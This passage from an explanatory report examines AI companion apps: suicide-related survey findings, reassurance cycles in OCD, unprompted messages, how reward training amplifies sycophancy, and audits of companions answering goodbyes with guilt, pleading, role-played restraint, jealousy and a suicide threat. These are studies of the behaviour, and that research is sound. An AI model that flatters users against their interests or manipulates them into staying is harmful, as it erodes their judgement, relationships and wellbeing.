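Thirty of the students, or 3%, wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One student believed that the app alone had stopped them on at least one occasion. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, and other students may have had similar experiences without mentioning them.

Still, the survey can't show how many suicides Replika prevented, or whether it prevented more than it contributed to. The 3% is a share of the people who answered the survey, not of all Replika users. People who had given up on the app within a month were not eligible, and those whose conversations went worst may have been unable or unwilling to respond. There was no comparison group, and respondents can't be sure what they would have done without the app. Replika was also unusual in late 2021, when the survey took place, because clinical psychologists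 had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges and the software immediately referred users to crisis lines if they typed keywords about suicide. These scripts and referrals may explain part of the benefit.

A companion that is available at a user's worst moment also has to respond well. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, cites the Replika figure alongside a test by Pichowicz and colleagues in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

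Most students did not say how Replika had affected their relationships with people. Among the 30, 37% said it had stimulated those relationships and 13% said it had displaced them, compared with 23% and 8% of the other students. For at least some users, support from a companion seemed to encourage relationships with other people.

### The reassurance cycle

The second path resembles a pattern clinicians know well from obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have *obsessions*, which are unwanted, distressing thoughts, and *compulsions*, which are things they do to reduce the distress. Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion.

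For example, a man touches a door handle and fears that he has caught a serious disease. He asks his wife, who tells him he hasn't, and his distress falls. But no answer can rule out every possibility, so the doubt soon returns, perhaps in a slightly different form, and he asks again. He has learned that asking brings relief, but he hasn't had the chance to learn that the distress would have faded on its own.

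The standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, interrupts this cycle. The patient touches the door handle on purpose and then doesn't ask for reassurance. According to current theory, he learns from the difference between what he expected and what happens, if he stays uncertain long enough to notice it. An early answer removes the uncertainty and may prevent the learning. When relatives answer every question, which clinicians call *accommodation*, symptoms often get worse. But relatives get tired or lose patience, and a therapist can ask them to stop.

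Zaboski and colleagues argue that chatbots provide accommodation without those limits. A user can reword a question or regenerate an answer until the answer fits the fear exactly, whereas a wife might answer only twice. Golden and Aboujaoude propose a similar framework for anxiety in general, in which repeated chatbot conversations reinforce avoidance. Aboujaoude told Crisis Now that therapists try to contain reassurance seeking, while chatbots supply as much reassurance as the person asks for.

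The clearest examples come from *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026), which analysed 100 Reddit posts about AI from a forum on OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI for compulsions. Some had switched to ChatGPT to spare their family and friends. One had stopped asking friends questions, which relieved them of a burden but also removed their main sign that something was wrong. This person suspected that the friends now thought the problem had improved.

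The posters' experiences differed. One person had felt more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT for reassurance, while another wrote that it always ended the spiral. A third reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering questions seeking reassurance. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not choose them at random, so this study has the same limits as the other Reddit research.

In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, some patients at a German psychotherapy clinic also reported seeking reassurance from chatbots by repeatedly asking whether physical symptoms meant a serious illness. Knowing about this cycle may not be enough to prevent it. A writer in Prospect described returning to ChatGPT repeatedly despite knowing that seeking reassurance online is an OCD compulsion.

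*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a simulated user with OCD who gradually comes to rely on the chatbot as the main way to calm down, and tests whether the chatbot goes along with this or directs the user to treatment and other people. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* that researchers tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, covering OCD and four other vulnerabilities, and found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns. However, no conversation lasted more than ten turns, which is too short for a habit to form.

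Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens a patient's learning. They infer that it does from the effects of human reassurance. The inference is reasonable, but distress may also lead people to use chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

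Most people who want comfort at night don't have OCD, and asking once whether Joan hates her doesn't mean Hannah is caught in a cycle. It would be more worrying if she asked the same question every night and each answer helped for less time. But people who ask repeatedly can also make progress. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is a first-person account of using ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years. Sometimes an answer reassured the writer but left them wanting to check again. Over the years, the writer went from searching for serious illnesses to recognising familiar symptoms more calmly and getting on with the day. The paper proposes *closure* as a design aim, meaning that a chatbot should help a person stop checking.

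Clinicians mostly advise restoring the wait that constant availability removes. The International OCD Foundation (IOCDF, 2026) suggests setting a timer when the urge to seek reassurance comes, starting at five minutes and gradually increasing the delay. For chatbots, Zaboski and colleagues propose starting with one question and no follow-ups or rewording, which they present as an idea for clinicians to test. A patient can also instruct a chatbot to refuse reassurance, but can get around the instruction at any hour by opening a new session.

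### When the companion writes first

So far, Hannah has opened the app because she was upset. Many companions can also send a message first, which turns availability into solicitation.

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants, to see how AI systems message users unprompted. Typically, a timer triggers the model while the user is away. The model receives some context, such as how long the user has been silent, and decides whether to write. If it does, the software sends the message to the user's phone.

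Companions and assistants used similar mechanisms, but different things triggered their messages. GAIA, an assistant, acted unprompted only for explicit reminders and tasks it was tracking. Miru, a companion, would send a casual hello if the user had been quiet for a while or hadn't replied to its last message. Its instructions told the model that a long absence might mean coldness. By that logic, if Hannah spent a weekend away with Joan and forgot about the app, her absence would be a reason to message her.

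Defaults also affect when a companion contacts the user and how it handles a refusal. The add-on dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes unless the model produces a specific marker for staying silent. The assistant Sentient holds its notifications during quiet hours, and the model can't override this because the program enforces it. GAIA relies on a written instruction not to repeat offers that the user has declined, so a refusal lasts only as long as the model follows the instruction. In the companion N.E.K.O, turning down a game only delays the next invitation.

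Feng and colleagues point out that a person can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, whereas ignoring a "thinking of you" message may feel like rejecting the companion. One user in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) recalled that a companion began to seem more like a person than a tool when it sent messages unprompted. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten users who had built companions that could do this. One knew that she had programmed hers to wake up, but still felt that it chose for itself what to do next.

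The researchers did not run the software, and commercial apps may work differently, but there are signs of similar practices. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (May 2025) quotes the law researcher Claire Boine, who received a message from Replika two minutes after downloading it, saying "I miss you" and offering a selfie. The same article describes a study of nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika, in which many users found it unsettling when the app told them it was lonely and missed them. Some felt guilty about not giving it enough attention.

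Unprompted messages could plausibly extend a habit to times when the user doesn't need comfort. If Hannah opens the app only when she is upset, she uses it less when her life improves, but a notification can bring her back on an afternoon when nothing is wrong. None of these studies measured whether that happens. Unprompted contact is also not always bad, since CareCall's check-in calls were unprompted and could lead to help from a person.

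### Nights, sessions and the missing trial

Scientific American reports an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular companion users, in which 42% used a companion a few times a week and 15% every day. More than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. Hannah's bad night, which went on until four, would be unusual by this measure.

However, loneliness may lengthen conversations. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 3,201 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, from two days in 2021 and 2022. The median conversation lasted about 23 minutes when the user expressed loneliness and about 10 minutes otherwise. Lonely users may have needed more time to feel better, or may have found it harder to stop.

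The evidence on sleep is thinner. Some patients at the German clinic used chatbots to help them sleep, and *Human 2.0* cites improvements in sleep from structured AI wellbeing programmes. Neither shows how an open-ended conversation at 2 a.m. affects sleep for the rest of the night. Total weekly minutes of use can't show this either, because they count half an hour at lunchtime the same as half an hour in the middle of the night.

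None of the studies described here isolates constant availability. To do that, researchers could give two groups the same companion, with the same memory and manner, and let only one group use it at night. They would then compare how well people slept, how often they talked to friends and how they coped when the companion was offline for everyone. If the group without night-time access slept better and was no lonelier, using the companion at night would look more like a habit than a source of relief. If that group lay awake feeling worse, the case for keeping the companion available at night would be much stronger.

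## Why companions agree too much and what agreement does

Many of an AI companion's replies take the user's side, and much of that tendency seems to come from how developers train the underlying models. Memory and constant availability don't fully explain it, since they affect what a companion can bring up and when it can reply.

### How ratings can reward agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it on examples of good answers and then use *reinforcement learning*. In this step, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the scoring criteria, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

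People can't score every reply by hand. Instead, they compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which one people would choose. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight bias in these comparisons can grow during training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A common formula for reward models is:

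probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose that many users describe a quarrel in which they were unfair, and ask whether they did anything wrong. Raters compare a reply that says "no" with one that says "yes", and choose the "no" 60% of the time. To match them, the reward model has to score the "no" about 0.41 higher. Training then changes how likely each reply is:

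new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores and away from the original model. If the original model said "no" to these users 40% of the time, the trained model would say it 50% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 3 and 84% at β = 5. The raters preferred "no" only 60% of the time.

This example gives all "no" replies one score and all "yes" replies another. In practice scores vary within each group, and agreement can have the lower average score even if raters usually prefer it. Suppose an agreeing reply beats nine ordinary corrections with 55% of the votes each time, but loses to one excellent correction by 95% to 5%. The corrections would then have the higher average score, because the formula gives a large loss much more weight than a narrow win.

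Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers, as companion users do when they tap a thumbs-up button.

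To see how often the bias occurs, the researchers took factual questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring reply from larger batches made agreement more common, as described, but on the majority it made agreement rarer. The results may differ for questions about quarrels, which have no established correct answer.

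### What raters prefer

In the Meta study that tested memory profiles, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether people prefer agreeable replies. They used three collections of human ratings: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public; and Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture a range of values. An AI grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user's claim, from strong challenge to explicit validation.

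| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and some of the preference for agreement was justified. When users made a valid factual claim, the gap in favor of agreement was over 14 points in the first two collections and 4.1 in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters like it.

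However, the averages hide the results for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, which are important for companions. An example is a user wrongly blaming a friend for a quarrel. For these claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer who trained a companion on votes like Chatbot Arena's would have reason to worry, while one who used Community Alignment might not. The researchers examined the ratings without training models on them, so they can't say how much sycophancy each collection would produce. They point out that a model trained on warranted agreement could learn to agree even when it shouldn't.

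*ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a widely used test of social sycophancy, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. This suggests that raters like gentle replies but don't particularly favor ones that take the user's side. The cause of social sycophancy is still disputed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks it through successive stages of three training pipelines, and its title indicates that it argues against preferences as the cause.

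### Training for kindness

Developers increasingly replace human raters with an AI judge and give it a rubric, a written list of what to reward. A rubric can introduce sycophancy by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric penalised replies that challenge the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

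The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each of 20 such rubrics and on 20 opposites that played the same value down. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average when the rubric emphasised the value and 36.9% when it played the value down. With a neutral judge, the figure was 37.9%. The gap between emphasising a value and playing it down averaged about 3 points, was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The average gap was only 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended.

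Three points is a modest effect, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the problem was in the wording, so a company could probably write a supportiveness rubric that rewards both kindness and telling people when they are wrong.

Training a model to be warm can have a similar side effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tuned models to be warmer and then tested them on factual questions. The warmer models made more mistakes, and the increase was greater when the user had stated a false belief.

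### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

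OpenAI later blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It described this as an early assessment and did not publish tests that separate the effect of the ratings signal from that of the other changes.

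The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions.

Users' ratings are a weak guide here because people give them straight away, before they see the consequences. Hannah may well tap the thumbs-up if a companion tells her at 2 a.m. that Joan was entirely to blame. If their friendship has ended by Thursday, Hannah is unlikely to scroll back and change her rating.

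### How often models take the user's side

A team at Stanford University and Carnegie Mellon University measured how common this is, and what it does to people, in a paper published in Science in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use a measure called the *action endorsement rate*:

action endorsement rate = replies that clearly affirm the user's action ÷ (replies that clearly affirm it + replies that clearly do not)

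Suppose 100 people describe a quarrel and ask for advice. Thirty replies say the person acted well, 20 say they didn't, and 50 offer tips without taking a position. The rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, although only 30 of the 100 people received clear approval.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the community had blamed the poster in every case. In a third set of 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed 47% of the actions.

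The headline result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This is best read as a gap of 49 percentage points, since the human baselines were 39% for the advice questions and 0% for the Reddit posts, and nothing can be 49% more than zero. (Readers may also come across slightly different figures from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' first version of the paper (2025), which has two of the three experiments described below.)

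A typical model gave a clear verdict on about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. If it affirmed the user in 87% of those, it clearly approved of only about a quarter of all the people who asked. But the team found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, so leaving those replies out may understate the problem.

Sycophantic replies can also be hard to spot. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model's reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. The reply did not use the word "right" or mention how the girlfriend might feel.

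### What agreement does to the person

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum where the community had blamed the poster. They read an AI reply that either approved of what they had done or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a model that was sycophantic or not. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

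| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

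The effects were smaller for real conflicts, possibly because people already have settled views about their own quarrels, whereas someone who has just read about an imaginary one has little else to base an opinion on. Half a point is still a noticeable change from a single conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

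Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of the explanation. If Hannah's companion talks only about Hannah, she has little reason to think about how the evening looked to Joan.

The first experiment varied the tone of the reply as well as its content. A friendly, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company therefore can't fix sycophancy by making its chatbot sound more like a machine. Criticism in a warm tone also seems to have worked about as well as criticism in a neutral one, so a companion can stay warm when it disagrees.

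In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labels reminding users that they are talking to a machine may be useful for other reasons, but they are unlikely to solve this problem.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. They also thought the sycophantic and critical models were equally objective, according to Stanford University. This is worrying because people who ask for an outside opinion can hear their own opinion repeated and believe it came from a neutral party.

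Each experiment compared approval with criticism, and none included a group who received no advice. So they can't show whether sycophancy made people less willing to apologise than they already were, or whether criticism made them more willing. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right. The researchers measured people's intentions after one conversation, not what they did later.

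*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did compare decisions made with and without AI, and its results are more reassuring. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. They first said which way they were leaning, and for some of the decisions they then chatted with an AI for about three minutes.

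The AI was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's existing leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart. Even slanted advice seems to have contained enough new information to change people's minds. When the researchers told the AI to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and most of the convergence disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than without AI.

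Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Cheng and colleagues found, since people may prefer approval to criticism and still find a very obliging chatbot tiresome.

I expect Hannah's case to resemble the quarrels more than the investments, because it involves her pride and a friendship, and there may be no overlooked fact that would settle the matter. But the research on quarrels lacks a comparison with people who used no AI, so we don't know whether Hannah would be more likely to ring Joan if she had never opened the app.

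### How newer models score

The models in the Science paper are now old, and researchers have tested their successors with different measures. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots as of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's side than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

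Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the *ELEPHANT* test on four models, both in the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use. The test counts how often a model validates the user, softens its criticism, accepts the user's framing, or tells both sides of the same conflict that they are not at fault.

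| Model | Sycophantic results in the app | Through the programming interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

For three of the four, the app was more sycophantic than the programming interface, so studies that use the interface may understate the sycophancy most people see. Apps often add their own instructions, perhaps including some to be warm, but the experiment could not identify the cause of the difference. These percentages combine four behaviours and are not comparable with the action endorsement rate.

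Companies' own figures are lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and sycophancy was more common when they argued, at 18% compared with 9%. Anthropic used these patterns to create training material, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often on relationships. The company can't say how much of the improvement came from that material, and Claude did the grading. In a separate Anthropic audit cited in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the newer Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

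Another approach is to train a model to consider people missing from the conversation. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, had a model list those affected by a conflict, write several replies, and judge which replies each person could accept. Training then favoured replies that nobody would veto. In Hannah's quarrel, the list would include Joan. Across four small models, the share of blameworthy Reddit posters the model excused fell from 75% to 34%. The simulated Joan would still be based on Hannah's description, but that is better than leaving her out.

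These studies tested general-purpose models, not companion apps. App makers give the underlying model a personality and instructions, so a companion app could be more or less sycophantic than the model it uses.

### When affirmation is right

Affirmation is often correct because people who ask for advice have frequently done nothing wrong. A companion that found fault with everyone would be as unreliable as one that praised everyone. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the poster, so those results don't show how a companion should answer someone who has behaved well.

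This matters most for people who are harshly self-critical. Suppose Hannah forgets to answer one message and types that she is a terrible friend who deserves to be alone. Agreeing with her would be false and cruel. The helpful reply is that one missed message doesn't make anyone a terrible friend. If she had written the same words after months of ignoring Joan, that reply would be flattery. To avoid sycophancy, a companion therefore has to consider what happened, because contradicting people or sounding stern isn't enough.

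Isolated people may also need affirmation that they get nowhere else. Shekhar and Mabaso (2026), in *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, analysed 8,757 YouTube comments on a news report about AI companions. Some commenters described companions as a response to harmful or disappointing relationships with people. Commenters saw constant validation as both supportive and limiting. The comments were posted on a single video and don't represent public opinion, but they fit De Freitas and colleagues' finding that a caring chatbot relieved loneliness much more than a formal one, largely because people felt heard.

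Feeling heard does not require approval. Telling Hannah "You were hurt when Joan turned up an hour late" acknowledges a feeling. "You were right to shout at her" endorses an action, and "Joan doesn't respect you" makes a claim about someone the companion has never met. One test is whether the statement would still hold after hearing Joan's side. If Joan had been at the hospital with her mother, Hannah would still have been hurt, but the other two statements would be much harder to defend.

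Some tests of sycophancy do not make this distinction clearly. *FIGS* (2026) points out that *ELEPHANT*'s validation score counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even when an honest and independent answer follows. Cold replies written to score well on *ELEPHANT* mostly failed a separate check for appropriate validation. Klem and Peters likewise accept that some of what they counted may be ordinary empathy. A developer who only minimised such a score could end up with a companion that is unkind and no more truthful.

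A good reply can support someone without endorsing their decision. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested how six commercial models respond to people who want approval for a premature decision. In one example, Claude Opus told a distressed user that it valued their conviction, but declined to call the decision a good one. It asked whether they wanted to go somewhere new or just to get away from where they were. The other five models did not become more cautious in this way when users were distressed.

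Users may hear approval in a reply that only acknowledges how they feel, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did in neutral replies. If Hannah's companion says only that her anger makes sense, she may conclude that shouting was fine. A better reply would say that being kept waiting hurt, that shouting probably hurt Joan too, and that Hannah could ask Joan in the morning why she was late.

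## What happens when users try to leave or the product changes

A user talking to an AI companion at night has to end the conversation herself, whereas a friend on the phone would eventually need to sleep. Friendships also end or fade when people move away, fall out or die, but a companion doesn't leave for any of these reasons.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call this the absence of natural endpoints, one of 18 traits that they think may harm users. Possible causes include software that doesn't age, companies that earn money for as long as the user stays, and development cycles too short for designers to see the later stages of a relationship. Companies may also design for what people want at the moment. A smoker who is trying to quit may still want a cigarette, and Hannah may want another hour with the app while wishing that she used it less.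 Knox and colleagues suggest that the absence of endpoints may lead users to feel responsible for the companion, struggle to stop, and lose time, money and contact with other people.

They present these links as hypotheses for others to test, and admit that an endless relationship may be no worse than a human one that ends in grief. They claim that a companion designed to end well would do less harm than one designed never to end.

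Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. The user had no plans to leave, but had found it hard to face the companion since thinking of this. Building an ending into a companion also isn't simple. Tamagotchis, digital pets from the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, which upset many children. Some later Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved out.

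### How apps respond to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which gives the software a chance to respond.

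The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app. Replies to these farewells were emotionally manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced no manipulative replies. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%.

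About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion role-played stopping the user from going, for example by grabbing their arm.

The audit doesn't show that the companies planned this. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users write many of these characters, such as Character.AI's "possessive boyfriend". A language model can also learn clingy dialogue from fiction. But Flourish, a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave.

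De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

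| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
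| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper claims up to 14 times more engagement, but that figure fits only the number of messages, which started from almost zero. The longest average delay was about a minute and a half, which is minor in itself but may be enough at 2 a.m. to start Hannah's conversation again.

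People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hint of something more to say made them curious, while the other replies mostly angered them, so they wrote back to object. Three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one person whom Jessie had supposedly grabbed by the arm offered to return after eight that evening.

These participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, after only 15 minutes with Jessie. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to require much of a bond.

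The hint kept people in the conversation longest but made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral farewell did. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have little reason to remove it. Pleading and role-played attempts to restrain the user put people off much more, so companies have some commercial reason to avoid them.

### Looking after the companion

De Freitas offers another explanation for why users find it hard to leave. People seek comfort when they are distressed, but they also want to comfort others who seem distressed. A companion that pleads with a user to stay appeals to this wish to give comfort, so leaving would mean losing a source of comfort and might also feel like abandoning someone in need. De Freitas suggests that this could draw people away from their friends, because they would give the companion some of the care they would otherwise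 give to other people.

The experiments with Jessie don't support this explanation. Of the five manipulative replies, the plea of need kept people for the shortest time, and guilt did not explain why people stayed. But few people feel responsible for a stranger after 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on more attached users. He also predicts that feeling responsible for a companion will help to explain why some users see less of other people, even after allowing for how much comfort the companion gives them. Both predictions still need testing.

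There is some evidence that simulated distress can affect people who barely know a machine. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small humanoid robot objected fearfully to being switched off. Participants left the robot on more often when it objected than when it didn't, and many gave compassion as a reason.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* examines longer relationships more closely, through interviews with 16 people who had started a romantic relationship with a companion as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, which made getting better seem like something he might need to apologise for. He immediately asked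 what was worrying it.

Some companions also discouraged contact with other people. One reacted so jealously to a user's boyfriend that she began calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend". When she travelled to see him, the app sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another companion criticised a user's dress before a party and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. A user had created that character from a book in which he had a mental illness. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she was reluctant to try another AI relationship.

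One companion behaved differently, telling a user that going out to meet people might be good for her, though it added that she would always have it in the meantime. When she later decided to delete the app after an exam, its farewell made her doubt the decision, but she still left. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study.

The researchers call these behaviours *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, designs that exploit people's wish to build and maintain relationships for the product's benefit. The commercial benefit was clear in one case, where a user's companion would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her daily free messages, after which she had to pay. In other cases it is harder to tell whether the behaviour came from the company's design, the character's script or the model's tendencies. The sample was small and included people who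 had posted publicly about their relationships, so the study can't show how common these behaviours are. Still, it documents the kind of long relationship that the experiments left out.

### When the company changes the companion

A user can also lose a companion without wanting to leave. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexually inappropriate content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for everyone, including the adults who paid for it. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, describe users who did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven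 weeks after the order, Replika let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

Negative posts on Reddit remained more common for nearly a month, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection*. In a survey soon after the change, users who felt their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health. Earlier research on identity helps explain this, because it found that people see a change in someone's morality or personality as more disruptive than a loss of memories.

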